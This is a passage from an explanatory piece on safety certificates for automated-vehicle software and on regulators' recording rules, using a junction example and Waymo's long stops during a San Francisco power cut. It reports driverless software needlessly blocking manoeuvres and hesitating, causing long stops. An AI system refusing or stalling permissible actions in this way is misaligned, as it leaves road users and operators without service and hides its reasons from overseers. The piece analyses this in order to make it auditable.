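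The repair remains valid if the other car is up to 3.2 m closer than measured, or up to about 0.7 m/s faster. Wang's six fields don't include these tolerances, but a designer could easily calculate and add them. They would also show that a minimal repair has no margin for error. The smallest request that works is about 1.3 m/s, and at that value any measurement error in the wrong direction breaks the rule.

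The signed lidar points in *Certified Control* partly cover the input, but not right-of-way labels or another driver's intentions. Manas and colleagues conclude that the main challenges arise where reliable perception, legal compliance and justifiable decisions meet. They also report that checking exactly whether a small disturbance to an image changes a system's logical conclusion is NP-hard, so researchers use approximate checks.

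Three other gaps concern the declared model:

- **Missing rules.** If nobody has declared a rule about cyclists, a certificate can be valid for a crossing that endangers one.
- **Wrong margins.** If a court expected a gap of 1.5 seconds, the same certified crossing would fall short by 0.1 seconds.
- **Missing changes.** The right change may not be on the list, like the request for 1.3 m/s at the junction.

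A certificate can be sound relative to its model without being evidence that the model matches what happens on the road. Wang's scripts replayed the saved decisions and found no failures, which is good evidence that the program applies its own definitions. Testing the model would require comparing the certificates with later events.

Certificates would make that comparison much easier than plain vetoes do, because each certificate contains a specific prediction. In the example, the other car should arrive after 5.0 seconds if it slows by 2 m/s. A manufacturer that kept such records could find out how often complying cars arrived earlier than predicted, and whether the errors were worse at particular junctions.

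### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask about vehicle types, fleets and serious events. The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 cover types of vehicle, not single manoeuvres. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A manufacturer could meet this overall performance standard without explaining any single manoeuvre.

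Recording requirements are more specific, but they concern events. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires a recorder that logs events such as activation, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar list. Such a log can show when a car began an emergency manoeuvre, but the rules don't require it to include the margins or the alternatives that the software rejected.

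From July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 lets police officers notify the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to have broken a traffic rule. These notices concern individual manoeuvres, but only ones the car carried out.

None of these provisions requires an account of a manoeuvre that a checker blocked. Blocking a manoeuvre needlessly usually causes no infraction or collision, so it wouldn't trigger them. Waymo's count of long stops during the San Francisco power cut included both stops caused by the cars' hesitation and stops caused by ordinary congestion. A record for each stop would have let regulators separate the two.

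Long stops would be a practical place to start, because Waymo can already count them. For each stop, a regulator could require a record of the violated rule, its margin, the changes the software tried and the limit that ruled out each change. Anyone with the record could then recompute the margins and see whether the software had searched for a remedy.
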